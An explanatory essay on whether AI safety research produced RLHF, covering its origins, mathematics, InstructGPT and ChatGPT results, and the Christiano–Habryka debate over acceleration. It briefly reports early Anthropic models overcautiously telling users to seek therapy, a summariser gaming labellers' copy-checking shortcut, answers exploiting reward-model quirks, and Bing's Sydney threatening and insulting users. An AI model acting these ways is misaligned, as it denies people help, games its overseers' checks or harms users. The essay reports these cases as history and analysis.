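# Did AI safety research produce the techniques AI laboratories now use? The record and its critics

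## What is AI safety research, and what would count as producing a technique?

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Some researchers work on alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or study a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour. Safety researchers work in universities, charities, government bodies and the frontier laboratories, which are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

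Supporters of AI safety research credit it with techniques that AI laboratories now use. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give the kind of answer that people prefer. They also point to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), listed RLHF among the accomplishments of effective altruism and called the technique "widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT". Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and effort, and it has long been a major funder of AI safety. Critics doubt that the techniques have made AI much safer, and people in the field partly agree. Adam Gleave, a researcher at the nonprofit FAR.AI,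 told colleagues in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025) that they still had no method that could reliably prevent unsafe outputs. Critics also consider the field insular, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes it as a community with shared commitments and "overlapping funding networks". Some suspect that warnings about superintelligence work as advertising, and Alexander reports that opponents of AI see effective altruists as "the PR arm of AI companies".

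### Who belongs to the field

Whether AI safety research can be credited with a technique depends on which research belongs to the field. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare several definitions of the field in *What Is AI Safety?*. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on biased algorithms or leaked personal data then counts on the same terms as research on future machines that escape human control. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems.

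Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers would say they hold the broad view if asked, but act on the narrow one. They argue for the broad view, partly because the narrow one doesn't fit the field's work well. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Training on human preferences, defending models against hostile inputs and interpreting their internal workings all concern present systems as much as future ones, so a definition tied to future catastrophe would exclude much of the work researchers consider central. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject a proposal to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which tries to find and reduce hazards in engineered systems. That definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power.

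Others define AI safety differently. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) extends the term to the security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks of frontier AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers only technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

The broad definition could nearly double the size of the field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword. They found 2,874 with only safety terms, 2,959 with only ethics terms, and 609 with both. The ethics tradition studies fairness, accountability and present social harms. Many of its papers aim to prevent harm, so they count as safety papers under the broad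 definition.

How much credit safety research deserves depends on how broadly it is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, the removal of hateful or dangerous material from training data, and the watermarking of AI-written text. On this view, an engineer who builds a hate-speech filter is a safety researcher, even if they have never thought about superintelligence. This makes it nearly a tautology that safety research produced the laboratories' safety techniques, because any work aimed at preventing harm qualifies. People actually argue about the narrower claim that a particular community, worried about advanced AI escaping human control, produced techniques that the whole industry now uses. Alexander makes a claim of this kind with his list, although he admits to grouping together effective altruists, the related rationalist movement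 and people who fear that AI will end in catastrophe.

Even in the narrow sense, "AI safety research" can refer to a subject or to the work of a group of people. Training today's chatbot to answer politely falls outside the subject if the subject is future catastrophe, but it counts as the group's work whenever members of the group did it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that two papers could report similar experiments while only one presents its results as a contribution to the safety of future systems. It makes sense to use the group definition when assigning credit, since people invent techniques and persuade companies to use them. The broad sense is enough when assessing benefit, because a technique that prevents harm does so whatever its author was worried about. Someone who switches between these senses in an argument can end up crediting a small community with the achievements of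 a much larger one.

### A short history

The narrow community began with a few small institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley gives its founding year as 2000 in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Roytburg and Miller trace the field's ideas to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Berkeley institute, who both wrote about machines far more intelligent than people as a threat to human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out a practical agenda of five research problems that machine-learning researchers could start on at once. The six researchers, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, deliberately wrote about accidents in ordinary systems, arguing that nobody needed to invoke superintelligence to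 discuss them. One of the problems was scalable oversight, which they illustrated with an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and that cannot ask the staff about every object. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah later went to Anthropic. The large companies now have safety teams, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts them below 5% of staff at each of five companies. The British government set up what is now its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. The American and British institutes recruited from the community, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), hiring Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, and Geoffrey Irving, known for a scalable-oversight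 method in which AI systems debate each other. The agenda has also widened. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, whose priorities include child safety and users' mental health as well as loss of control.

### How developers make a chatbot

The disputed techniques are used at particular stages of building a chatbot. A chatbot runs on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights little by little so that the network's outputs score better on some objective. The stages differ mainly in their objective, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them in roughly the following order.

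In pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers call the result a base model. It has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but is not reliably helpful. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

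In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers. The method is simple, but people have to produce the examples, and the model learns only from answers they can supply.

In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, and the training algorithm makes highly scored answers more likely in future. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. Many qualities people want from a chatbot, such as tact, can't be checked this way, so in RLHF the score comes from human preferences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that this is useful because, on complex language tasks, people find it easier to judge whether an answer is good than to write one. Someone who couldn't write a decent wedding speech can still pick the better of two. This advantage disappears when the model's work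 becomes too difficult for people to judge, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

Developers then build the trained model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Such a system may also include filters that block harmful content. Developers usually alternate between further training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

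Safety techniques can be applied at almost any of these points, from cleaning the training data to filtering the finished product's answers. RLHF is applied after pretraining, in a stage that also makes the model useful. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, improvements in capabilities since early 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. A method that shapes behaviour after pretraining may therefore make a model both safer and more capable, and it is hard to credit safety researchers with the gain in safety without also asking about the gain in capability.

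### Five separate claims

The statement that safety research "produced" RLHF can mean any of five things. They need different evidence.

1. The field invented the technique. Dated publications can settle this, provided that the search includes earlier work by people outside the field.
2. The field made the technique work. An idea may need years of experiments before a company can use it, and the people who ran the experiments may not be the ones who had the idea.
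3. Laboratories adopted the technique because of the field. The evidence here is about who brought it into the company and what reasons the company had for using it.
4. The technique arrived sooner, or in a better form, than it would have without the field. This is the counterfactual claim. Nobody can observe the other history, so the evidence is always indirect: whether outsiders were close to the same result, and whether companies had commercial reasons to look for it.
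5. The technique lowers risk. This calls for a comparison of harm with and without it, including any new harm that the technique brings.

Each of these can hold while the next fails. Suppose researchers at a road-safety charity are the first to think of the seat belt, but their strap tears in every test crash. They have invented the seat belt, but somebody else will have to make it work. If they do find a strap that holds, carmakers may ignore it until a law forces them to fit belts, in which case the legislators deserve the credit for adoption. Or carmakers may adopt the charity's design a week before one of their own engineers would have finished the same belt. The charity then caused the adoption, but drivers gained almost nothing from its work. Even a belt that arrives ten years early saves nobody if drivers don't buckle it, or if they feel so secure that they drive faster and crash more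 often. The later items can also hold without the earlier ones, since a belt that saves lives does so regardless of who invented it.

In much of the argument over AI safety's record, people offer evidence for one of these claims as proof of another. Alexander's 2023 list counted an accomplishment if effective altruists "either provided the funding or did the work". That is a reasonable rule for a movement's list of achievements, and in a footnote Alexander supports the RLHF entry by naming members of the movement who co-wrote the original paper. This is evidence about who invented and developed RLHF, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI or a competitor would have arrived at it anyway, or whether the world is safer for having it. Calling RLHF the breakthrough behind ChatGPT doesn't show that it reduced risk, and may weaken that case, because a critic who thinks ChatGPT set off a dangerous race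 will count the same fact against it.

It is just as easy to read too much into adoption. Gleave urged researchers to develop safety techniques so good that every developer would want them, and gave RLHF as the example to follow. Gleave said "There's no law that says you have to use RLHF", but that a company without it would be at a disadvantage. If Gleave is right, the spread of RLHF is strong evidence that it makes models better products. It is much weaker evidence that the laboratories adopted it for safety, since a company with no interest in safety would have had the same reason to use it.

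## Where did RLHF come from, and how does it work?

In RLHF, developers first use people's choices between answers to build a program that scores answers, then train the language model to earn higher scores. OpenAI and Anthropic both built their first assistants this way, following a method OpenAI had developed for summarising Reddit posts.

### The algorithm

Developers start with a language model that can already write passable answers. They give it a prompt, let it write two or more answers, and ask a person, usually a paid contractor, which is best. They ask for comparisons because people struggle to give consistent numerical scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported this problem and found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in simulated tasks.

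Next the developers train a second network on the comparisons. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r, for the quality of the answer. The training assumes that the scores of two answers, a and b, determine how likely a person is to prefer a:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Suppose the prompt asks for a polite note cancelling dinner, and the reward model scores answer a at 2 and answer b at 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a person would choose a with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The chance is 50% with no gap, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference counts. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

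At first the scores are nearly random. For each comparison, the training algorithm computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks the note that the model gave a 73% chance, and 1.31 if they pick the other one, in which case the algorithm changes the scores more. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has looked at.

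That makes reinforcement learning affordable. The language model answers a large set of prompts and the reward model scores every answer, so no person has to sit and watch. The usual algorithm in the early work was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. It doesn't maximise the bare score, though. The full reward for an answer y to a prompt x is:

R = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

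Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives this answer, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made an answer that scores 2 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the total is 1.7. Another answer might score 2.1 only because it contains an odd phrase that raises the reward model's score. If that answer has become 1,000 times as likely, the penalty is about 0.7 and the total is 1.4, so the algorithm favours the ordinary answer.

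The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people compared, a weakness that also matters for safety tests. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, training without the penalty would have led to incoherent text. Developers differ on how much of the penalty they need. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set β at only 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty. They relied more on collecting new comparisons on their latest models and retraining everything about once a week.

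### Work outside the safety field

Most of these parts are much older than the worry about superintelligence. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea of putting good and bad outcomes on a scale back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, then through Jeremy Bentham to Frank Ramsey, who made it quantitative in 1931. The word "reward" comes from psychologists' experiments on animal behaviour, and the mathematics of maximising reward over time comes from control engineering in the 1950s. Lambert and colleagues think RLHF inherited the doubtful assumption that success has a fixed definition. An engineer steering a machine can usually give one, but people's preferences change and conflict, and some economists doubt that anyone can measure them at all.

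The preference formula dates from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. The psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard developed a general version for human choice. Researchers are still arguing about it. *Similar Models, Broken Odds: Where Luce's Axiom Fails in Chatbot Arena* (2026) takes its subtitle from a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. The paper also reanalyses some 177,000 comparisons of summaries that OpenAI released, using a formula in which the effect of a given gap in quality can depend on who is judging and how closely related the two summaries' authors are.

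Computer scientists had also been trying to get programs to learn goals from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, a program watches someone act and works out what reward they seem to be pursuing. Like RLHF, it addresses the problem that nobody can write the goal down, but it needs a person who can demonstrate the task. Lambert and colleagues remark that the RLHF literature seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning. Russell later became prominent for warning about the dangers of misaligned AI, so even this early work has some connection to the safety field.

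Other researchers had people judge a program's behaviour instead of demonstrating the task. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER, from 2009, learned a reward function from a human trainer's feedback, on tasks simple enough to master quickly. Around 2011 and 2012, several groups turned to people's preferences between behaviours. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had people compare whole runs of a program's behaviour, while Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli proposed comparing short stretches. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues formalised "preference-based reinforcement learning".

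Supporters usually treat *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) as the origin of RLHF. In that paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's, and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed Wilson's. They also described the earlier systems' limits. Akrour's handled movements with four degrees of freedom, or small puzzles, and depended on hand-coded features. Wilson's experiments used simulated judges instead of people.

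### The 2017 experiment

Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind, and the sixth author, Tom Brown, listed no employer. Their practical reason for the work was that reinforcement learning had succeeded mostly where someone could write down a clear score, as in a game, and a way around this would make it useful for far more tasks. Their safety reason was that a crude score for a task like scrambling an egg might lead a robot to satisfy the score without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano and colleagues linked this danger to concerns raised by Bostrom and Russell and in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and said that communicating people's actual goals to machines would be "a significant step" towards addressing them.

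The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games, and hid the real score from the learning program. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better clip in each pair. Each choice took three to five seconds. Meanwhile, the program kept practising against the reward model, which the researchers kept updating with the new choices.

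With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real score. The Atari games were harder, and results varied even with 5,500 comparisons. At best, in the racing game Enduro, the method outperformed ordinary training. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the program something to learn from long before it could pass a car by luck. At worst, the program failed to pass the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

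In the best-known result, the researchers used 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. They didn't have to write a formula for a backflip, and there was no score to compare the result with. In another test, they collected comparisons only at the start of training. A program playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on forever. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the program learns.

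The method's low cost mattered as much as the backflip. People judged less than 1% of what the program did, and their time for a full set of Atari comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Earlier researchers had shown that a machine could learn from preferences, and Christiano and colleagues said their main contribution was showing that it could do so cheaply with modern neural networks.

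### From games to language

Two years later Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI tried the method on the company's base model GPT-2. The team again included Christiano, Amodei and Brown, now joined by Geoffrey Irving. They argued that complicated human values are easiest to express in words, so reward learning had to work for language to make reinforcement learning "practical and safe". They took the drift penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to generate music and dialogue.

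Training worked well on the simple tasks. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was a positive tone, and 86% when it was vivid description. Training worked less well for summarising. With 60,000 comparisons, the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences from the text and skipping the preamble. The labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Some labellers apparently checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and the model learned to pass that test.

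Researchers outside OpenAI were also training models with human feedback. In the same month, Böhm and colleagues published *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), in which they learned a reward from 2,500 human ratings of 500 news summaries and used it to train a summariser. They presented this as a way to write better summaries with less data. Earlier researchers had already used human feedback as a reward in translation and dialogue.

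In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fixed the copying problem mostly by managing their labellers better. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their choices against the researchers' own. The labellers came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The team also used larger, GPT-3-style models and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

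The model trained on this feedback had 1.3 billion parameters, or network weights. In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by Reddit users. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, was preferred in 43%. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explains some of the gain, but labellers still preferred those of the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 65% of the time after a correction for length. Stiennon and colleagues gave "longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems" as part of their motive.

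OpenAI then applied the method to answering questions. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers to train a reward model. People preferred the best system's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. This system used no reinforcement learning, but generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model helped less. People preferred its answers to those from imitation alone 58% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of 64. Part of the benefit credited to RLHF therefore comes from the reward model rather than from reinforcement learning.

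### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

InstructGPT, a project of OpenAI's alignment team, brought these techniques into a commercial product. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers each, so one prompt could yield up to 36 comparisons. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest GPT-3, because a smaller model took less compute and trained more stably. In the last stage, PPO trained the language model on 31,000 prompts. The team also continued some of the original pretraining during this stage, because RLHF alone had made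 the model worse at several standard language tests.

These figures come from head-to-head comparisons between the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT and versions of GPT-3 of the same size. Writers often quote the results without saying what was compared.

| Rival model | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with no further training, given only the user's prompt | 85% (±3) |
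| GPT-3 with no further training, helped by a prompt containing examples | 71% (±4) |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' answers | 73.4% (±2) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% (±4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, another such collection | 79% (±4) |

The 85% overstates what RLHF did, because InstructGPT had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, while plain GPT-3 had been through neither. The 73.4% is the better measure of what learning from preferences adds to imitation. (It is surprisingly higher than the 71%, given that labellers generally rated the supervised model above the prompted one, but the margins of error overlap.) The most quoted finding, that labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a plain GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, calls for the same caution, because the small model was trained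 on the contractors' written answers as well as their rankings. The chart usually shown for this finding scores every model by how often it beat the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, not plain GPT-3.

The final RLHF run for the large InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, spending on alignment was a better investment than building larger models. They also reported that on tasks where the model should have relied on the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. The results on harmful output were mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, no fewer when given no such instruction, and far more when asked to be toxic. During training the contractors had put helpfulness to the user first, and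 in most cases the model followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

Anthropic, where Amodei and Brown had moved, took up that problem. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues set the goal of an assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They began with simpler methods, such as placing 14 invented conversations before the user's question, and found that learning from ranked preferences worked much better than imitation.

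Bai and colleagues then ran the full procedure on a 52-billion-parameter model. In some conversations the contractors asked the model for help, and in others they tried to provoke it into harmful answers. The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Early versions were so cautious that they told users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure, which the researchers partly fixed by training on more requests for help. Small models lost some general ability in the process, while larger ones improved on most standard tests. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their contractors on only about 63% of choices, so the preferences used in training were those of a particular group of paid workers.

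OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small changes to the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies. The underlying model came from the newer GPT-3.5 series. John Schulman, who led the team, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in an interview that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tried the chatbot before its release and "no one really raved about it". He thought it succeeded because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps slightly less prone to making things up.

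### Who invented it and who made it work

The components of RLHF came from outside AI safety research. Statisticians and psychologists supplied the preference formula, and robotics and machine-learning researchers had already trained programs on human comparisons by 2012. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to methods for ranking search results, including some that learned from users' clicks. The 2017 paper that Alexander counts as the original also traces the idea to earlier work.

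The case for crediting safety researchers with developing RLHF is much stronger. Christiano co-wrote the 2017, GPT-2, summarisation and InstructGPT papers. Amodei co-wrote the first three and both Anthropic papers. Leike helped to write the 2017 paper and then co-led the InstructGPT project. At each stage the researchers tied the work to the problem of controlling more advanced AI, and the InstructGPT team described RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. This continuity of people and stated purpose is about as good as evidence on such a question gets.

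Schulman's account supports this. He told Manke that papers on the subject had existed "for a while", but that the first version resembling the modern method came from OpenAI's safety team. He joined the work later, around the time GPT-3 finished training, because he "saw the potential in that whole research direction". Schulman had invented PPO with colleagues at OpenAI and had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so it is hard to say whether to count him as a safety researcher.

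People outside the safety teams also contributed a great deal. Researchers would have had little to apply RLHF to without the GPT models, whose developers were mostly pursuing capabilities. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* presented a similar method for language without mentioning superintelligence, which is relevant to whether companies would have developed RLHF anyway. The fairest conclusion is that safety researchers took an existing idea that worked on toy problems and, over about five years, turned it into a method that a company could use on its main product.

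### RLHF in 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, human preferences were the main training signal after imitation learning. Developers have since found other ways to use people's comparisons and other sources for the reward score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the same comparisons but skips the reward model and reinforcement learning. If a model has been trained perfectly on the reward with the drift penalty, the reward of any answer equals β log(π/π₀) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The preference formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the constant cancels. Developers can therefore replace r with β log(π/π₀) in the formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

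If training has made the preferred answer twice as likely as at the start and the rejected answer half as likely, the difference between the two logarithms is log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.5, the reward gap is 0.69, and the formula gives a 67% chance that a person would choose the preferred answer. Training continues to widen this gap. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists DPO among several similar methods, including one that only needs each answer to be labelled "desirable" or "undesirable". DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, but it keeps the human comparisons, the 1952 formula and the penalty for drifting.

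Automatic checks for mathematics and programming depart further from RLHF, because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. An early result from Askell and colleagues suggests why both kinds of reward have a place. Learning from preferences beat imitation when answers varied in quality, as with summaries, but made little difference when answers were simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. RLHF is still used for matters of degree, such as helpfulness and judging when to refuse.

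Even there, people no longer supply all the preferences. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used an AI model's judgments to train for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. RLHF is now one stage among several, though Gleave's 2025 remarks suggest it is still important. Outsiders can't say much more about how much it contributes. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that companies had historically neither released their reward models nor let anyone evaluate them rigorously.

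## Would companies have developed RLHF anyway, and did it speed up the AI race?

ChatGPT's success intensified an old dispute in the AI safety field. Some safety researchers had argued for years that RLHF would make AI easier to sell and so speed up the race they feared. Christiano, who had left OpenAI in early 2021 to work on theory, responded to them two months after ChatGPT's release in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety researchers, disputed Christiano's defence in the comments. Both men gave numerical estimates, so readers can see where they disagree.

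### Christiano's defence

Since 2015 Christiano had favoured a simple plan for alignment, in which people judge a model's actions by their likely consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and developers train the model to take the actions people rate highly. He expected basic versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do damage faster than anyone could react. But before 2017, he writes, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in its deeper problems. He worked on RLHF to overcome that objection. More ambitious schemes, such as AI systems debating each other, also learn from expensive judgments, so someone had to get the basic version working first.

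Christiano thought this work did little harm. In early 2023 he considered RLHF unimportant to companies' income, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He expected it to matter more as models improved, but thought that by then companies would have had strong reasons to develop it themselves. In a footnote added later, he made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top ten. He thought this work might have brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

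He also argued that holding RLHF back would have caused problems later, because people would have underestimated what models could do and progress would have come more suddenly once they found out. Safety researchers call this kind of untapped potential an overhang.

Christiano acknowledged that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work only became productive with models better than GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. This is a serious weakness in his case, because developing RLHF early is worth much less if nobody can build on it for years.

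### The $10 billion estimate

Habryka said he was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF hardly mattered, since he saw it as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But the underlying model had also improved a lot, as Christiano pointed out. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect, though people sometimes quote the full $10 billion as his estimate for RLHF alone.

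Christiano thought $10 billion was unreasonable and asked how much money was going into AI in total. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, with about $100 billion in startups and new organisations and most of the rest inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by about 50% from year to year, or $100 billion to $250 billion, and that half of this variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that half to reach $10 billion, which seemed about right to him for the biggest AI product in years.

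Christiano readily agreed with the claim in this form. Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of a total investment of $200–500 billion. He guessed that a rise of that size would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, by one or two weeks. If the rise lasted only a year, he thought the effect would be less than a week. Habryka estimated the effect of ChatGPT at 8 to 16 weeks.

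Almost every step in this calculation is a guess. Another commenter doubted the investment total because $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment at each of four big technology companies, which seemed far too many for firms with 100,000 to 200,000 staff. The commenter thought $50 billion was more likely for all the major companies combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups brings the total to $150 billion and raises ChatGPT's share to nearly 7%.

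The conversion from money to weeks is less well supported. Christiano said it depended on factors such as how fast investment was growing, but he didn't show a calculation. A rough check is how long investment would have taken to grow by the same amount anyway. If it doubles every year, it grows by 2% in about a week and a half and by 5% in less than four weeks. If it grows by 30% a year, the same increases take about four and ten weeks. Christiano's figure therefore fits a boom but looks low for slower growth.

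Habryka's figure is larger partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, and so would do three to five times as much to hasten it. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka raised this to 8–16 weeks by allowing for a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race, and by assuming that the new money would attract more.

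All these figures are for ChatGPT's whole effect. If RLHF was responsible for half of it, Christiano's estimate falls to a week or less and Habryka's to between four and eight weeks. These lower figures still assume that nobody else would have developed RLHF. If another company had done so a year later, much of the investment would have come a year later too. Christiano made this point himself and suggested that they discuss how much investment had been brought forward, and by how long.

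The calculation also leaves out Habryka's main worry, the number of companies in the race. He thought Google and Microsoft were much less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, and that governments would find it harder to regulate AI once both companies were committed to it. Another commenter thought regulation could become easier, since large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

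### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had much the same impact if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. He thought the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and ChatGPT was a free and easy way to find out. Habryka considered this the main point of disagreement. He thought good examples would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave OpenAI finer control, including over the offensive remarks that had ruined earlier chatbots.

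They argued over two models that OpenAI sold to software developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained the first by supervised fine-tuning and the second by RLHF, and released the second a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the second model was a real but modest improvement. One user in the thread, who worked with OpenAI's models most days, said the big improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

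This comparison is weak evidence of what would have happened if nobody had collected human ratings because, as several commenters pointed out, text-davinci-002 had also learned from them. OpenAI had asked people to rate a model's answers and then trained it to imitate the best ones, so the test compares two ways of using ratings. Both models were also built on GPT-3.5, so the earlier improvement over GPT-3 was partly due to better pretraining. Average quality also may not be what matters to a company, since a model can do only slightly better on ordinary tasks and still be much safer to release to millions of people, some of whom will try to make it misbehave.

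The InstructGPT experiment is better evidence, because labellers clearly preferred the RLHF version to a supervised model of the same size. But this doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have failed without RLHF.

Habryka's more dramatic example was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted people. Fortune (2023) reported that, months before the launch, Sydney had called a user in India "delusional or paranoid" when the user mentioned sharing screenshots of their exchange. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF and that this had produced an "economically unviable" product.

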